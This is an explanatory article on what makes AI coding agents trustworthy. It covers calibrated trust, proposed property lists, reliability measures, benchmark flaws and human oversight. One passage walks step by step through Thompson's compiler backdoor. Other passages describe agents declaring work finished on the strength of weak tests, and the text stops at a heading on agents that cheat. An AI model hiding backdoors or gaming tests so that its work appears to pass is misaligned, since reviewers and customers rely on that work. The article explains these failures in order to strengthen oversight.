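# Trustworthy AI-assisted software development: the properties it requires and the role of human oversight

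## How AI tools write software and what it means to trust them

AI-assisted software development is the use of AI systems to write, test, repair and deploy programs. Most of these systems run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code and produce new text or code in response to an instruction. Early systems suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Newer ones take a request in ordinary English, work on it alone, and return a finished code change. The engineer's job then shifts from writing code towards deciding whether to rely on code that a machine wrote. Most research on that decision uses the term "trust".

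### One change, from request to running software

Software teams keep their code in a shared codebase and alter it one change at a time. Suppose an online shop can refund a whole order but not part of one, and a manager gives the instruction to add partial refunds. The author of the change first plans it by working out which files handle payments, where staff will enter the amount, and what the program should check before it pays out. The author then edits the code and writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The edits and tests go into a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that a person or an AI reviewer examines in code review. If the review goes well, the team merges the change into the codebase and deploys it so that customers use the new version. Somebody then has to maintain it, often for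 years.

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that plans a software task, edits files and runs commands by itself, does the refund job. It adds a check that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid, and writes a test in which a customer who paid 100 gets 60 back. The test passes, and the change is reviewed, merged and deployed without problems. Some weeks later, a customer who paid 100 claims 60 twice. Each claim is below 100, so the program pays both, and the shop has refunded 120 on a sale of 100. The check should have compared each claim with the amount not yet refunded. That was 40 after the first refund, so the second claim should have failed. This is a silent defect, an error that no available test or visible failure reveals.

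It is hard to say at which step the mistake happened. The manager never wrote that the refunds on an order may not add up to more than its price, because that is obvious to a shopkeeper. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of US and European computer scientists, calls natural language "lossy" for this reason. Unstated conditions are lost when people put what they want into words, and again when those words are turned into code, with no sign that anything is missing. The agent's plan did not restore the condition, its test tried one refund per order, and the reviewer saw a passing test.

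### Which steps the tools take over

Code completion, the oldest kind of tool, only speeds up typing and leaves every step to the programmer. According to *Agentic AI Software Engineer* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model becomes an agent when a wrapper lets it call software tools, such as a test runner or a command line, and choose which to call and in what order. The designer decides how much choice the model gets. RepairAgent, a research system for fixing bugs, moves through set stages and has only some of its tools available at each one. Agentless, another research system, does not let the model choose the order of steps.

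Agents in a team take different roles and pass work to one another. ChatDev, a research system that imitates a software company, has executive agents that settle requirements and design, a programmer agent that writes the code, and reviewer and tester agents that send it back with corrections. The table shows a typical division of the work, though teams vary widely in how much they let an agent do without asking.

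| Step | Code completion | One coding agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Person | Person | Person sets a goal, an agent expands it |
| Plan | Person | Agent, sometimes with a person's approval | Planning and design agents |
| Edits | Person, with suggested lines | Agent | Programmer agent |
| Tests | Person, with suggested lines | Agent | Tester agent |
| Pull request | Person | Agent | Agent |
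| Review | Person | Person, AI reviewer or both | Reviewer agent, with or without a person |
| Merge | Person | Usually a person | A person, or the agents if the team allows it |
| Deployment | Person | Usually a person | Usually a person |
| Maintenance | Person | Agent, on request | Agents, on request |

Developers have adopted AI tools quickly. In yearly surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share using AI tools in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own AI agents, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

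*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) asked the same developers to estimate how they had produced their code in the previous month. On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves without any. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Only about 22% left more than four fifths of their code to agents. Senior developers did so more often than juniors, and people who work mainly in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand. These figures are self-reported from memory, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the general picture that nearly everyone delegates something and most people still write some of the code.

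Developers also delegate less to AI towards the end of the sequence. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers who work with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This gives some protection against an agent that does damage directly, but none against the refund defect, because that reaches customers through a deployment that a person carried out.

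### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's or an organisation's willingness to rely on a tool despite uncertainty and risk. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of the tool or the process around it, that justify that reliance. Researchers have proposed several lists of these properties. Either trust or trustworthiness can exist without the other. The standard account of how this happens predates AI coding tools by two decades and uses examples from ships and factories.

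*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An engineer who merges the refund change unread because the agent's last ten changes worked is making the same mistake. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A team does the same if it still writes routine tests by hand after a year in which an agent got every such test right.

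Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation where its assumptions do not hold and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. Both are failures of reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas trust in their account is an attitude. Beliefs about a tool shape a person's attitude towards it, which shapes their intention to rely on it and then whether they do. This puts trust one step before the willingness to rely, which another much-cited definition treats as trust itself. Reliance also depends on effort and workload. Someone may trust a tool but not use it because setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or may use a tool they distrust because they have too much work.

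Many programmers seem to use AI tools without trusting them. In a Google Cloud (2025) survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least a fifth of them used AI at work despite having little or no trust in its code. Adoption figures are therefore poor evidence that programmers trust these tools, and even weaker evidence that the tools are trustworthy.

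Lee and See recommend appropriate trust, and they describe three ways in which trust can fail to match the tool. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the tool can do. Overtrust exceeds the tool's capability and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a team replaces an agent that gets 60% of its changes right with one that gets 95% right, and keeps checking exactly as before, the team's trust has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. Suppose an agent gets 99 of 100 page-layout changes right but only 80 of 100 changes to payment logic. Given an even mix of the two, an engineer who expects it to get nine in ten right everywhere would be about right on average but would trust it too much with payment logic. In what follows, "calibrated trust" covers all three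 and means trust that rises and falls with how dependable the tool is on the task at hand.

Developers say their trust depends on the task. Of the 14,304 respondents to the question in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and another 16.3% trust it for low-risk tasks only. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions, and 12.3% do not trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow combines the favourable answers into 87% with "some level of trust" and compares that with 31% the year before, but the answer options changed between the two surveys, so the difference does not measure a change in trust. Easy verification, the largest group's condition, is not enough to justify trust, because the refund change would meet it. That change came with an easy-to-run test and passed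 it.

Users cannot observe an AI tool's trustworthiness directly. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which they judge it only from cues, such as the tool's output or a display of the files it consulted, either by evaluating them carefully or by using rules of thumb. The study followed 71 computer science students, about half of whom had never used the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, through one lecture and then a ten-day project in which each student added a feature to a Python program of roughly 23,500 lines. Average trust rose after the lecture and over the study as a whole. After the project, the students also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its output. Their trust seems to have become more specific, but the surveys recorded their attitudes and not how well those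 attitudes matched Copilot's accuracy, so it is unclear whether their trust became better calibrated.

### Relying on tools one cannot inspect

Programmers have always relied on software they did not write and could not fully check. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, gave the classic statement of this problem in his Turing Award lecture. The lecture is about the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs.

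Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, argues in three stages. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra material. Second, the C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version compiles each new version. Once a programmer has defined a symbol as character number 11 and compiled the compiler, its source can use the symbol without stating the number, because the binary now contains the definition. Third, Thompson added a rule to the compiler that inserts a back door when it compiles the Unix login program, so that login accepts a password Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this rule, so a second rule inserts both rules when the compiler compiles its own source. Once this version has been compiled and installed, both rules can be deleted from the source. The installed compiler still inserts them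 when it compiles the clean source, so the login program keeps its back door "with no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out trusting any software, since nobody builds both their own compiler and their own processor. It is also a little too strong, because a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure from a later PhD dissertation. The usual version rebuilds the compiler from its source, starting from an unrelated compiler, and checks whether the final binary matches the suspect one. Still, checking the last product in a chain may reveal little about the tools that made it.

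*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends this to teams of agents. In its example, a developer approves a design from one agent, and a second agent writes code to fit it. The developer never goes back to the design but still depends on it, because the code assumes it is right. If such a team took on the refund job, a planning agent might write that a refund may not exceed the price of the order, a programmer agent might implement exactly that, and a tester agent might confirm that the code does what the plan requires. The shop would still lose 20, even though the programmer and tester followed the plan correctly. The paper also compares a patch that a developer reads before accepting with an identical patch that an agent commits unread. A subtle mistake in the unread patch may go unnoticed until it fails in live use, so one should ask for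 more evidence beforehand. The paper's framework is conceptual and was not tested on data, so it doesn't show how often errors pass down a chain like this.

The refund error only partly resembles Thompson's back door, which was deliberate and left no trace in the source code. The error is accidental and is visible in one short line of the source that anyone can read, though no one can read the language model that wrote it in the same way. Inspection can therefore still work on agent-written code, if someone has the time and knows what the line should do.

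### Why anyone trusts human-written code

Thompson suggests, in a line under his lecture's title, that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than any assurance about the code. In everyday practice, trust in software often works this way. Roychoudhury and colleagues ask why people accept human-written code more readily than AI-generated code, even though human programmers also produce bugs and security holes. Part of their answer is that a human author can take the blame. The author can also answer questions, and has a reputation in the organisation that colleagues weigh when they accept a change. Tests add technical grounds for this trust.

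The most serious loss when an agent writes code may be that there is no author to ask about it later. Suppose an engineer wonders, six months on, why the refund check uses the full price. A human author might remember the reason, though Roychoudhury and colleagues concede that the author might have left the company. An agent will offer an explanation, but unless the team kept a record of the original session, it can only infer the reason from the code. Burns and colleagues expect that as developers move away from the code, the reasons behind design choices will disappear and later teams will inherit systems they cannot easily maintain.

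Reputation is also a weaker basis for trusting an agent than for trusting a colleague. A colleague builds a personal record over years and has something to lose, whereas an agent's record belongs to a product whose maker can replace the underlying model at any time. Developers also switch products quickly. According to JetBrains, between January and mid-2026 the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% to 39% and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while Cursor's share fell from 18% to 12%. Many of those developers were judging a tool they had known for a few months. Blame for an agent's mistakes falls on whoever instructed it or merged its work, and that person may not have read the code closely.

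Tests remain more reliable because they run the same way whoever wrote the code. Roychoudhury and colleagues therefore want AI-written code to be checked more heavily with testing, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and machine-checked proofs, at least until agents are commonplace. Adoption figures indicate that agents are now commonplace, but that doesn't mean they have earned the trust given to a colleague. A test is also most useful when it is written independently of the code it checks. In the shop example, the same agent wrote both the code and the test from the same one-line request, and both omitted the same condition.

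## Which properties have been proposed

Passing tests is not enough to justify relying on an agent's work, and several research groups have listed what else is required. They agree on correctness but much less on other properties. Some of the disagreement is real, but much of it arises because the groups are judging different things. Some lists describe a tool or the code it produces, others describe an artificial colleague, and one describes the arrangement under which someone relies on an agent.

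### Judging the tool and its code

The oldest of these properties come from research on trust between people at work. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) name Lee and See's model and a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman as especially influential. In the 1995 model, people trust someone who seems to be competent at the task (ability), to have goodwill towards them (benevolence) and to keep to principles they accept (integrity).

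*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts ability, benevolence and integrity to language models that write code. Ability means accuracy, efficiency and reliability. Benevolence means fitting the user's immediate goals, such as a working refund feature, and long-term goals, such as still being able to program in a few years. Integrity concerns how the model's makers trained it, for instance whether they used biased, outdated or insecure code.

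Of the proposed properties, benevolence is the hardest to transfer from people to software. Baltes and colleagues report a dispute over whether trust applies to AI at all, since some argue that a system without consciousness cannot betray anyone. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. Engineers can mostly avoid this dispute by checking whether an agent's work serves the user's goals, which does not require settling whether the agent wishes anyone well.

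Lo (2023), in *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering*, divides the properties differently, into intrinsic and extrinsic factors. Intrinsic factors concern the tool's own work, namely whether it gives accurate results, explains them, and provides evidence for its claims. If a tool flags code as vulnerable, for example, it should produce an input that exploits the weakness. Extrinsic factors concern the law and outside attackers, and include privacy, resistance to attack, and respect for software licences. Licences matter because an assistant may reproduce open-source code whose licence forbids its use in a closed commercial product. Lo adds that a trustworthy tool may still be a poor partner, for example if it keeps breaking a programmer's concentration. Lo calls a good partnership synergy, meaning that person and tool achieve more together than the sum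 of what each would achieve alone.

*Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest list, with seven technical and seven human factors. The technical ones are correctness, security, performance, maintainability, compliance with good practice, testing, and safe dependencies (the outside software that the code needs). The human ones are explainability, bias and ethics, familiarity, over-reliance, experience mismatch, collaboration, and fit with the team's practice. The list mixes different kinds of things. Correctness is a property of code, testing is a way to get evidence of correctness, and over-reliance is a mistake that a user can make even when the code is flawless. The published article seems to separate some of these. In their slides about it, *Agentic AI SE*, Ray and Roychoudhury (2026) keep five technical factors as things that need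 trust and list testing and dependency analysis among the ways to achieve it.

### Judging the agent as a colleague

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, start by asking when an agent counts as a software engineer at all. They set four conditions:

1. It handles work beyond coding, such as changing requirements, design and operations, and refines its work when information is incomplete.
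2. It plans and uses tools.
3. It collaborates, which includes coordinating, taking feedback and negotiating.
4. It respects human values and constraints, justifies its decisions, and supports accountability and oversight.

They mean this to be a stricter standard than writing code autonomously. The agent in the refund example planned its work, ran tools and opened a pull request, but it would probably fail the first condition because it never asked the manager whether several refunds on one order could add up to more than the price.

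Aleti and colleagues name four main groups of properties that make an AI software engineer trustworthy. Technical quality covers correctness, reliability, performance, robustness, security and cost. Transparency and accountability cover explanations, records that link an output to its origins, and clear responsibility. Epistemic humility means that the agent communicates its uncertainty and its limits. Ethical alignment covers fairness, privacy, legal compliance, safety and sustainability. Ethics is also part of their definition of an AI software engineer, so on a strict reading, an agent with no regard for ethics would fall outside the definition rather than count as an untrustworthy engineer.

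Aleti and colleagues think it unlikely that any one property is sufficient for trustworthiness, or that any one is always necessary. Yet they also write that an agent cannot be trustworthy if it is frequently wrong, which makes correctness necessary. The second statement is easier to defend, because it is hard to think of a setting in which good explanations alone would make frequent errors acceptable.

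Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, makes a rival proposal with three main requirements. An AI teammate should draw on the software's whole history, including requirements, bug reports and earlier changes. It should explain its work in engineering terms. When several specialised agents collaborate, people should be able to inspect and interrupt them. Melo also wants a record of what an agent suggested, what evidence it relied on, and who approved the suggestion.

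Melo's example happens to be a refund service too. An agent repairs a crash and the failing test now passes, but the patch silently converts amounts of money from the project's exact number format into floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. To catch such cases, Melo proposes scoring a patch from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the request, the project's conventions, its technical constraints, and the way the team fixed similar faults before. The overall score is a weighted average,

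*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄, with weights that add up to 1.

With equal weights, a patch that is perfect on three criteria and scores 0 on conventions gets 0.75, the same score as a patch that is slightly untidy on all four. Melo therefore recommends reporting the scores separately. Combining a list of properties into a single trust figure carries the same risk, since the average can hide a disqualifying fault.

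### Judging the arrangement

V and colleagues ask two questions before listing the properties. The first is who relies on whom, and they distinguish three scenarios: a developer relies on an agent, one agent relies on another, or an organisation relies on a system of agents or on what that system produced.

They then distinguish four configurations of trust by how the reliance works. In assistive trust a person remains the main decision-maker, and in delegated trust the agent acts with little human control. These are the two ends of a scale of autonomy. Process trust concerns repeated rounds of work, such as writing, testing and revising. Propagated trust concerns results that outlive the session and that other people or agents build on. The difference matters because a mistaken assumption in a design is easy to correct during discussion but much harder to correct once code depends on it.

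Only then come the five properties:

- Functional adequacy: the output does what the task requires.
- Contextual groundedness: the work fits the actual project, with no invented functions or false assumptions about the codebase.
- Verifiability: people can check, test or explain the output and its assumptions.
- Stability: the agent behaves consistently across similar requests and conditions.
- Failure impact: how severe a failure would be, and how easily people could detect it and recover.

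Some of these properties depend on others. Code written without understanding the project may work in isolation but fail once merged, so adequacy depends on groundedness. If an agent behaves differently from one run to the next, checking one run reveals little about the others, so verification is less useful without stability. A failure is also harder to repair when nobody can trace its cause.

Two scales with two ends each should give four configurations, such as "delegated and propagated", but V and colleagues count the four ends themselves as the configurations. An unread patch that later code builds on is both delegated and propagated, and a profile with one slot for the configuration cannot record both. Giving each scale its own slot would easily fix this.

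| Proposal | What it judges | Main properties | Performance | Ethics or privacy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo | AI tools for software work | Accuracy, explanation, evidence; privacy, licences, resistance to attack | Not a separate factor | Privacy and licences | Research roadmap |
| Khati and colleagues | Language models | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Yes, as efficiency | Yes, under integrity | Literature review, survey of 25 people |
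| Roychoudhury and colleagues | AI-written code and how developers receive it | Seven technical and seven human factors | Yes | Yes | Opinion article |
| Aleti and colleagues | Agents as engineers | Technical quality, transparency and accountability, epistemic humility, ethical alignment | Yes | Yes | Vision paper |
| Melo | Agents as teammates | Context, explanation, inspectable collaboration, a record of decisions | Left to existing measures | Not a separate requirement | Research agenda |
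| V and colleagues | A particular act of reliance | Adequacy, groundedness, verifiability, stability, failure impact | Excluded | Excluded | Conceptual framework |

### Whether performance and ethics belong

V and colleagues exclude performance because efficiency "does not bear on whether reliance is warranted", and ethical alignment because it concerns an agent's conduct in general. Aleti and colleagues disagree on both. They argue that a correct system may still be untrustworthy if it is far too slow or expensive, and that ethical failures can erode trust even when they are invisible in the code.

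Suppose the shop's agent repairs the refund check. The new code correctly compares each claim with the amount not yet refunded, and every test passes. But the agent also writes each customer's name and address to a log to make later debugging easier, and this leaks personal data because an outside contractor can read the log.

Aleti and colleagues' list handles this case better because it includes privacy, so a reviewer looks for leaks whether or not the manager thought of them. V and colleagues could reply that the leak is a fault in one particular patch, so their framework covers it under failure impact. But somebody has to count the leak as a failure before its impact can be assessed. The manager asked for a working refund limit and got one, so if nobody wrote down a rule about personal data, the patch looks adequate.

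Performance matters in some settings and not in others. Suppose the repaired check searches every order the shop has ever taken. It is instant in a test with ten orders but takes 40 seconds during the Christmas sale, by which time the payment system has timed out. A correct answer that late is useless here, though the same delay would not matter in a monthly report. V and colleagues argue that which properties matter depends on the setting, so it is odd that they drop performance for every setting. They could fairly reply that speed, where it matters, is part of the task and belongs under functional adequacy, but that would move performance to another heading rather than exclude it.

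The agent's own speed and cost, however, don't make a patch less dependable, even if it takes three hours and a large bill to produce. V and colleagues are right about this, and Aleti and colleagues seem to confuse what is worth buying with what is safe to rely on. But the item V and colleagues strike out comes from Roychoudhury and colleagues, who define performance as whether the code is efficient and scalable, and that kind of performance can matter for trust.

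The case for ethics is harder to make than the case for privacy. Suppose the manager asks for a tool that flags likely refund fraud, and the agent writes code that relies on postcodes, so it flags honest customers from poor districts far more often than other honest customers. The manager may be fully satisfied. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines an AI model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract, where a contract is roughly an expectation about what the model will do. By this definition, the agent kept the manager's contract but broke the one a customer would reasonably expect, which is that the shop treats honest people alike.

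V and colleagues leave out that customer. They present developers, agents and organisations as the complete set of relying parties. Aleti and colleagues count society as a stakeholder. Much of the dispute is therefore about whose reliance counts, and people who never chose the tool but bear the consequences of its mistakes have a strong claim to be included.

A workable rule is to include a property if its absence would give someone affected by a code change a good reason to object to the change. That rule covers privacy, licence compliance, fairness and the speed of the code, but not the energy used to train the model. That energy is the same for every patch the agent writes, so it matters when deciding whether to use the agent at all.

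### The same patch, read and unread

V and colleagues also argue that no list of properties is enough by itself. They rest this on their comparison of a patch that a developer reads with an identical one that an agent commits unread. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Relying on a patch is justified only if there is enough evidence that the properties that matter hold.
2. How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the patch is wrong, including whether anyone would notice in time.
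3. Whether anyone would notice depends partly on whether someone reads the patch before it takes effect.
4. The text of the patch is the same in both cases, and so are its correctness and its fit with the project.
5. So two identical patches can call for different amounts of evidence, and a list that describes only the patch cannot say how much is enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 100 of an agent's patches contain a subtle mistake, and a human reader catches three of them. Two faulty patches then reach customers, compared with five if nobody reads the patches. For unread patches to be equally safe, the agent would have to make only two such mistakes per 100 patches, and the team would need evidence that its error rate is that low.

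Failure impact is itself on the list, and it differs between the two cases because it includes how easily people detect a failure. A list can therefore include this difference, but nobody can fill in that entry by studying the patch alone. They also have to know who will read it, what runs afterwards, and whether the team can undo the change. The argument still holds in this slightly weaker form, which Aleti and colleagues would probably accept, since they too say that trustworthiness depends on which combination of properties justifies reliance in a given setting.

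V and colleagues' third premise, that a developer who reads a faulty patch will catch the fault, is weaker than it looks. The reviewer of the original refund change missed its fault. If reviewers catch only one faulty patch in five, review makes little difference. A team that knows only that somebody approved a patch can't tell how much evidence the approval adds.

### What the evidence can say about the lists

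Most of these proposals, like V and colleagues' framework, have no supporting data, and their authors acknowledge this. Melo offers "testable proposals rather than validated results", and Aleti and colleagues call theirs a vision paper. Lo calls for interviews, experiments and field studies to find out which factors matter, partly because practitioners may be wrong about what drives their own trust.

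Khati and colleagues asked only 25 practitioners how they define trust, and 40% of them were students. Some included security in their definitions, which none of the 18 software engineering papers in the accompanying review had done. Sixty percent had trouble telling trust from trustworthiness or saw no difference. Khati and colleagues say their own definitions still need testing in real work.

The best test so far concerns an older list called PICSE, which Johnson and colleagues drew from interviews with software practitioners. It sorts trust factors into five groups: personal, interaction, control, system and expectations. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) turned the list into 17 survey items and collected usable answers from 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft in early 2024. If the five groups were sound, answers within a group should rise and fall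 together. They did not do so closely enough, and the original grouping scored 0.104 on a standard measure of misfit, where a good model stays below 0.06. A new grouping with four factors and ten of the items scored 0.048, but this is weaker evidence because the same answers seem to have been used both to find the new grouping and to test it.

Choudhuri and colleagues then estimated how strongly each factor was associated with trust when the others were held fixed. When the perceived quality of the system and its output was one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.60 standard deviations higher. The corresponding figures were 0.24 for keeping to the developer's goals and 0.14 for practical and educational value. The estimate for ease of use, 0.02, was too small to distinguish from zero.

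These figures describe what makes developers trust a tool, but developers may trust a tool that doesn't deserve it. In the new grouping, safe and secure practices share a factor with accuracy and polished presentation. Developers who rate a tool highly on one tend to rate it highly on the others, but a well-presented patch can still contain a security flaw. Support for checking the output dropped out of the model because it fitted no factor cleanly, which doesn't mean that checking is unimportant. To test a list of trustworthiness properties, researchers would have to measure them on many patches and see which ones predict later problems. V and colleagues suggest counting how often teams revert or amend patches they had accepted.

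### Six properties to examine

Until someone runs such a study, the choice of properties has to rest on argument. Six properties cover most of what the lists share, along with what the unread patch adds, and each addresses a question that the others leave open.

Reliability comes first because every proposal requires it under some name, and because the other properties are of little use without it. It includes stability and, where the task demands it, speed. Verifiability is a separate property because an agent may be right without anyone being able to show it. Checks range from a single test to a machine-checked proof. Transparency covers information that checking the finished code cannot reveal, such as what the agent assumed, what it skipped and how sure it was. Aleti and colleagues want reviewers to inspect selected evidence of this kind instead of all the raw output.

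V and colleagues treat security as part of failure impact because they regard preventing attacks as a control, not a property. This gives security too little weight, since attackers, unlike ordinary mistakes, seek out the weakest spot in a program and can also target the agent itself. The leaking log is also a security problem. Accountability determines who must answer for a harmful patch, including one that breaks a licence or treats customers unfairly.

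Human oversight differs from the other five properties because no tool can have it alone. It depends on people who understand the work well enough to correct or stop it and have the time to do so. Experienced users seem to worry about this. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 13 of 21 respondents named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, 12 named the loss of their own understanding of the codebase, and 10 named security vulnerabilities, the third most common answer.

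## Reliability of the results

A coding agent handles a task correctly if its change does what the task requires, including any conditions that everybody took for granted. It is consistent if it does equally well each time it gets the same request. It is robust if it does equally well when someone words the request slightly differently without changing the meaning.

An agent can do well on one of correctness, consistency and robustness and badly on another. Suppose a shop's manager asks an agent ten times, from scratch each time, to write the code for partial refunds. If all ten versions compare the refund claim with the full price of the order, the agent is consistent but wrong every time. If nine versions compare it with the amount not yet refunded and one doesn't, the agent is usually correct, but a team that runs it once can't tell which version it has. If the agent gets all ten right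 when the request reads "let staff refund part of an order" and all ten wrong when it reads "add partial refunds", it is consistent under each wording but not robust to the change, and a team that always uses the same wording won't notice.

A single good result is weak evidence of an agent's reliability because each run is only one sample of what the agent could produce (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

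### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let *p* be the chance that an agent succeeds on one run. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all *k* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Two measures follow:

- Chance of at least one success in *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- Chance of success in all *k* runs = *p*ᵏ

An agent with a 90% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs, since it fails all eight only once in 100 million times. But it succeeds in all eight only 43% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

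Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose failures resemble failures in actual use. "At least once" suits a job where a good attempt is easy to recognise, such as finding an input that crashes a program, while "every time" suits one where each result goes straight into use, such as a nightly update. For the refund change, eight attempts are better than one only if the team can pick out a correct version. The test with a single refund wouldn't help them do so, because all eight versions would pass it.

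The second formula also applies to a long task in which every step has to succeed, so the task can be hard even when each step is easy. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, 2025) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. That success rate is low for code that customers will use, and a team that wants 80% has to give the model shorter tasks.

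### When errors are not independent

Both formulas give wrong results if some tasks are harder for the agent than others. The three imaginary agents in this table all succeed on 90% of runs overall, and each tries the same task eight times.

| Agent | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | Nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | Nearly 100% | 58% |
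| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The last agent is very consistent, and retrying is useless because it will never solve the tasks it fails. An engineer who assumed independence would expect far too much from a second attempt. (If the eight runs are eight different tasks picked at random, all three agents complete the whole set only 43% of the time.)

Steps within a task also depend on one another, because later steps build on earlier ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Restoring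 a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

Most of these runs involved research questions rather than programming jobs, and an AI model did the annotation. Wang and colleagues also found that no response in any run removed the error, but this is partly because they studied only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded, and so would not have been in the sample.

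### What repair adds

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a check finds and repairs a share *d* of the errors before the next step begins. The chance that all *n* steps end up right is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step and 100 steps, this gives a 37% chance of ending with no errors if none are repaired, 61% if the check repairs half of them, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nine in ten errors has exactly the same effect as using an agent that makes a tenth as many, and it may be much easier. The calculation assumes that repairs don't introduce new errors and that the check can catch the kind of error the agent makes. For the refund error, *d* was zero because the agent wrote a test with the same gap as its code.

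*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measures error repair in a real project, a 21,000-line Python tool. Anthropic's Claude models wrote all of the code, including the tests, from 678 instructions. In 14.3% of the cases in which the AI generated code, the test suite later caught a real error in it. The AI fixed these errors before committing the code, so they left no trace in the project's history. A study of only the finished commits would therefore have overestimated the AI's accuracy and underestimated its ability to correct itself.

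The 14.3% includes only cases in which the tests caught an error. The tests would have missed errors in roughly another 3.6% of cases if they caught four errors in five, or in another 14.3% if they caught half, and the figure is consistent with either. It also comes from a single project.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

An agent normally stops when it judges that it has finished, often because the tests it can see have passed. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check accepted only 44% of it, so a submission from that model was poor evidence that the work was correct.

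The outside check may be faulty as well. Coding benchmarks in the SWE-bench family give an agent a real problem from an existing software project and use tests to decide whether its patch solves it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of the widely used SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, 30 of which are broken. It may have passed all 30 broken tasks and 50 of the 70 sound ones, or 10 broken tasks and all 70 sound ones, so its success rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. That range is wider than the gap between many competing models, so a small lead on such a benchmark means very little unless the broken tasks affect the models alike.

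OpenAI had earlier found design problems and contamination in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data included its tasks or solutions. The model may then reproduce a memorized fix, which reveals little about how it would handle an unfamiliar codebase. Tasks from public projects are especially at risk because their fixes are public too. A company can avoid the problem by testing agents on its own recent, unpublished changes, though it will have fewer tasks.

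Even a sound, uncontaminated test covers only part of what a maintainer wants. Melo's patch that converted money to floating-point numbers made the failing test pass, but a careful maintainer would still have refused to merge it. They would also reject a patch that duplicates an existing function or hides an error message without fixing its cause, even if it passed the tests. A benchmark that only runs tests would count all three patches as successes. Better tests and specifications would cover more of what a maintainer wants, but some reasons for rejecting a patch, such as needless complexity, are hard to express as a test.

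### Agents that cheat

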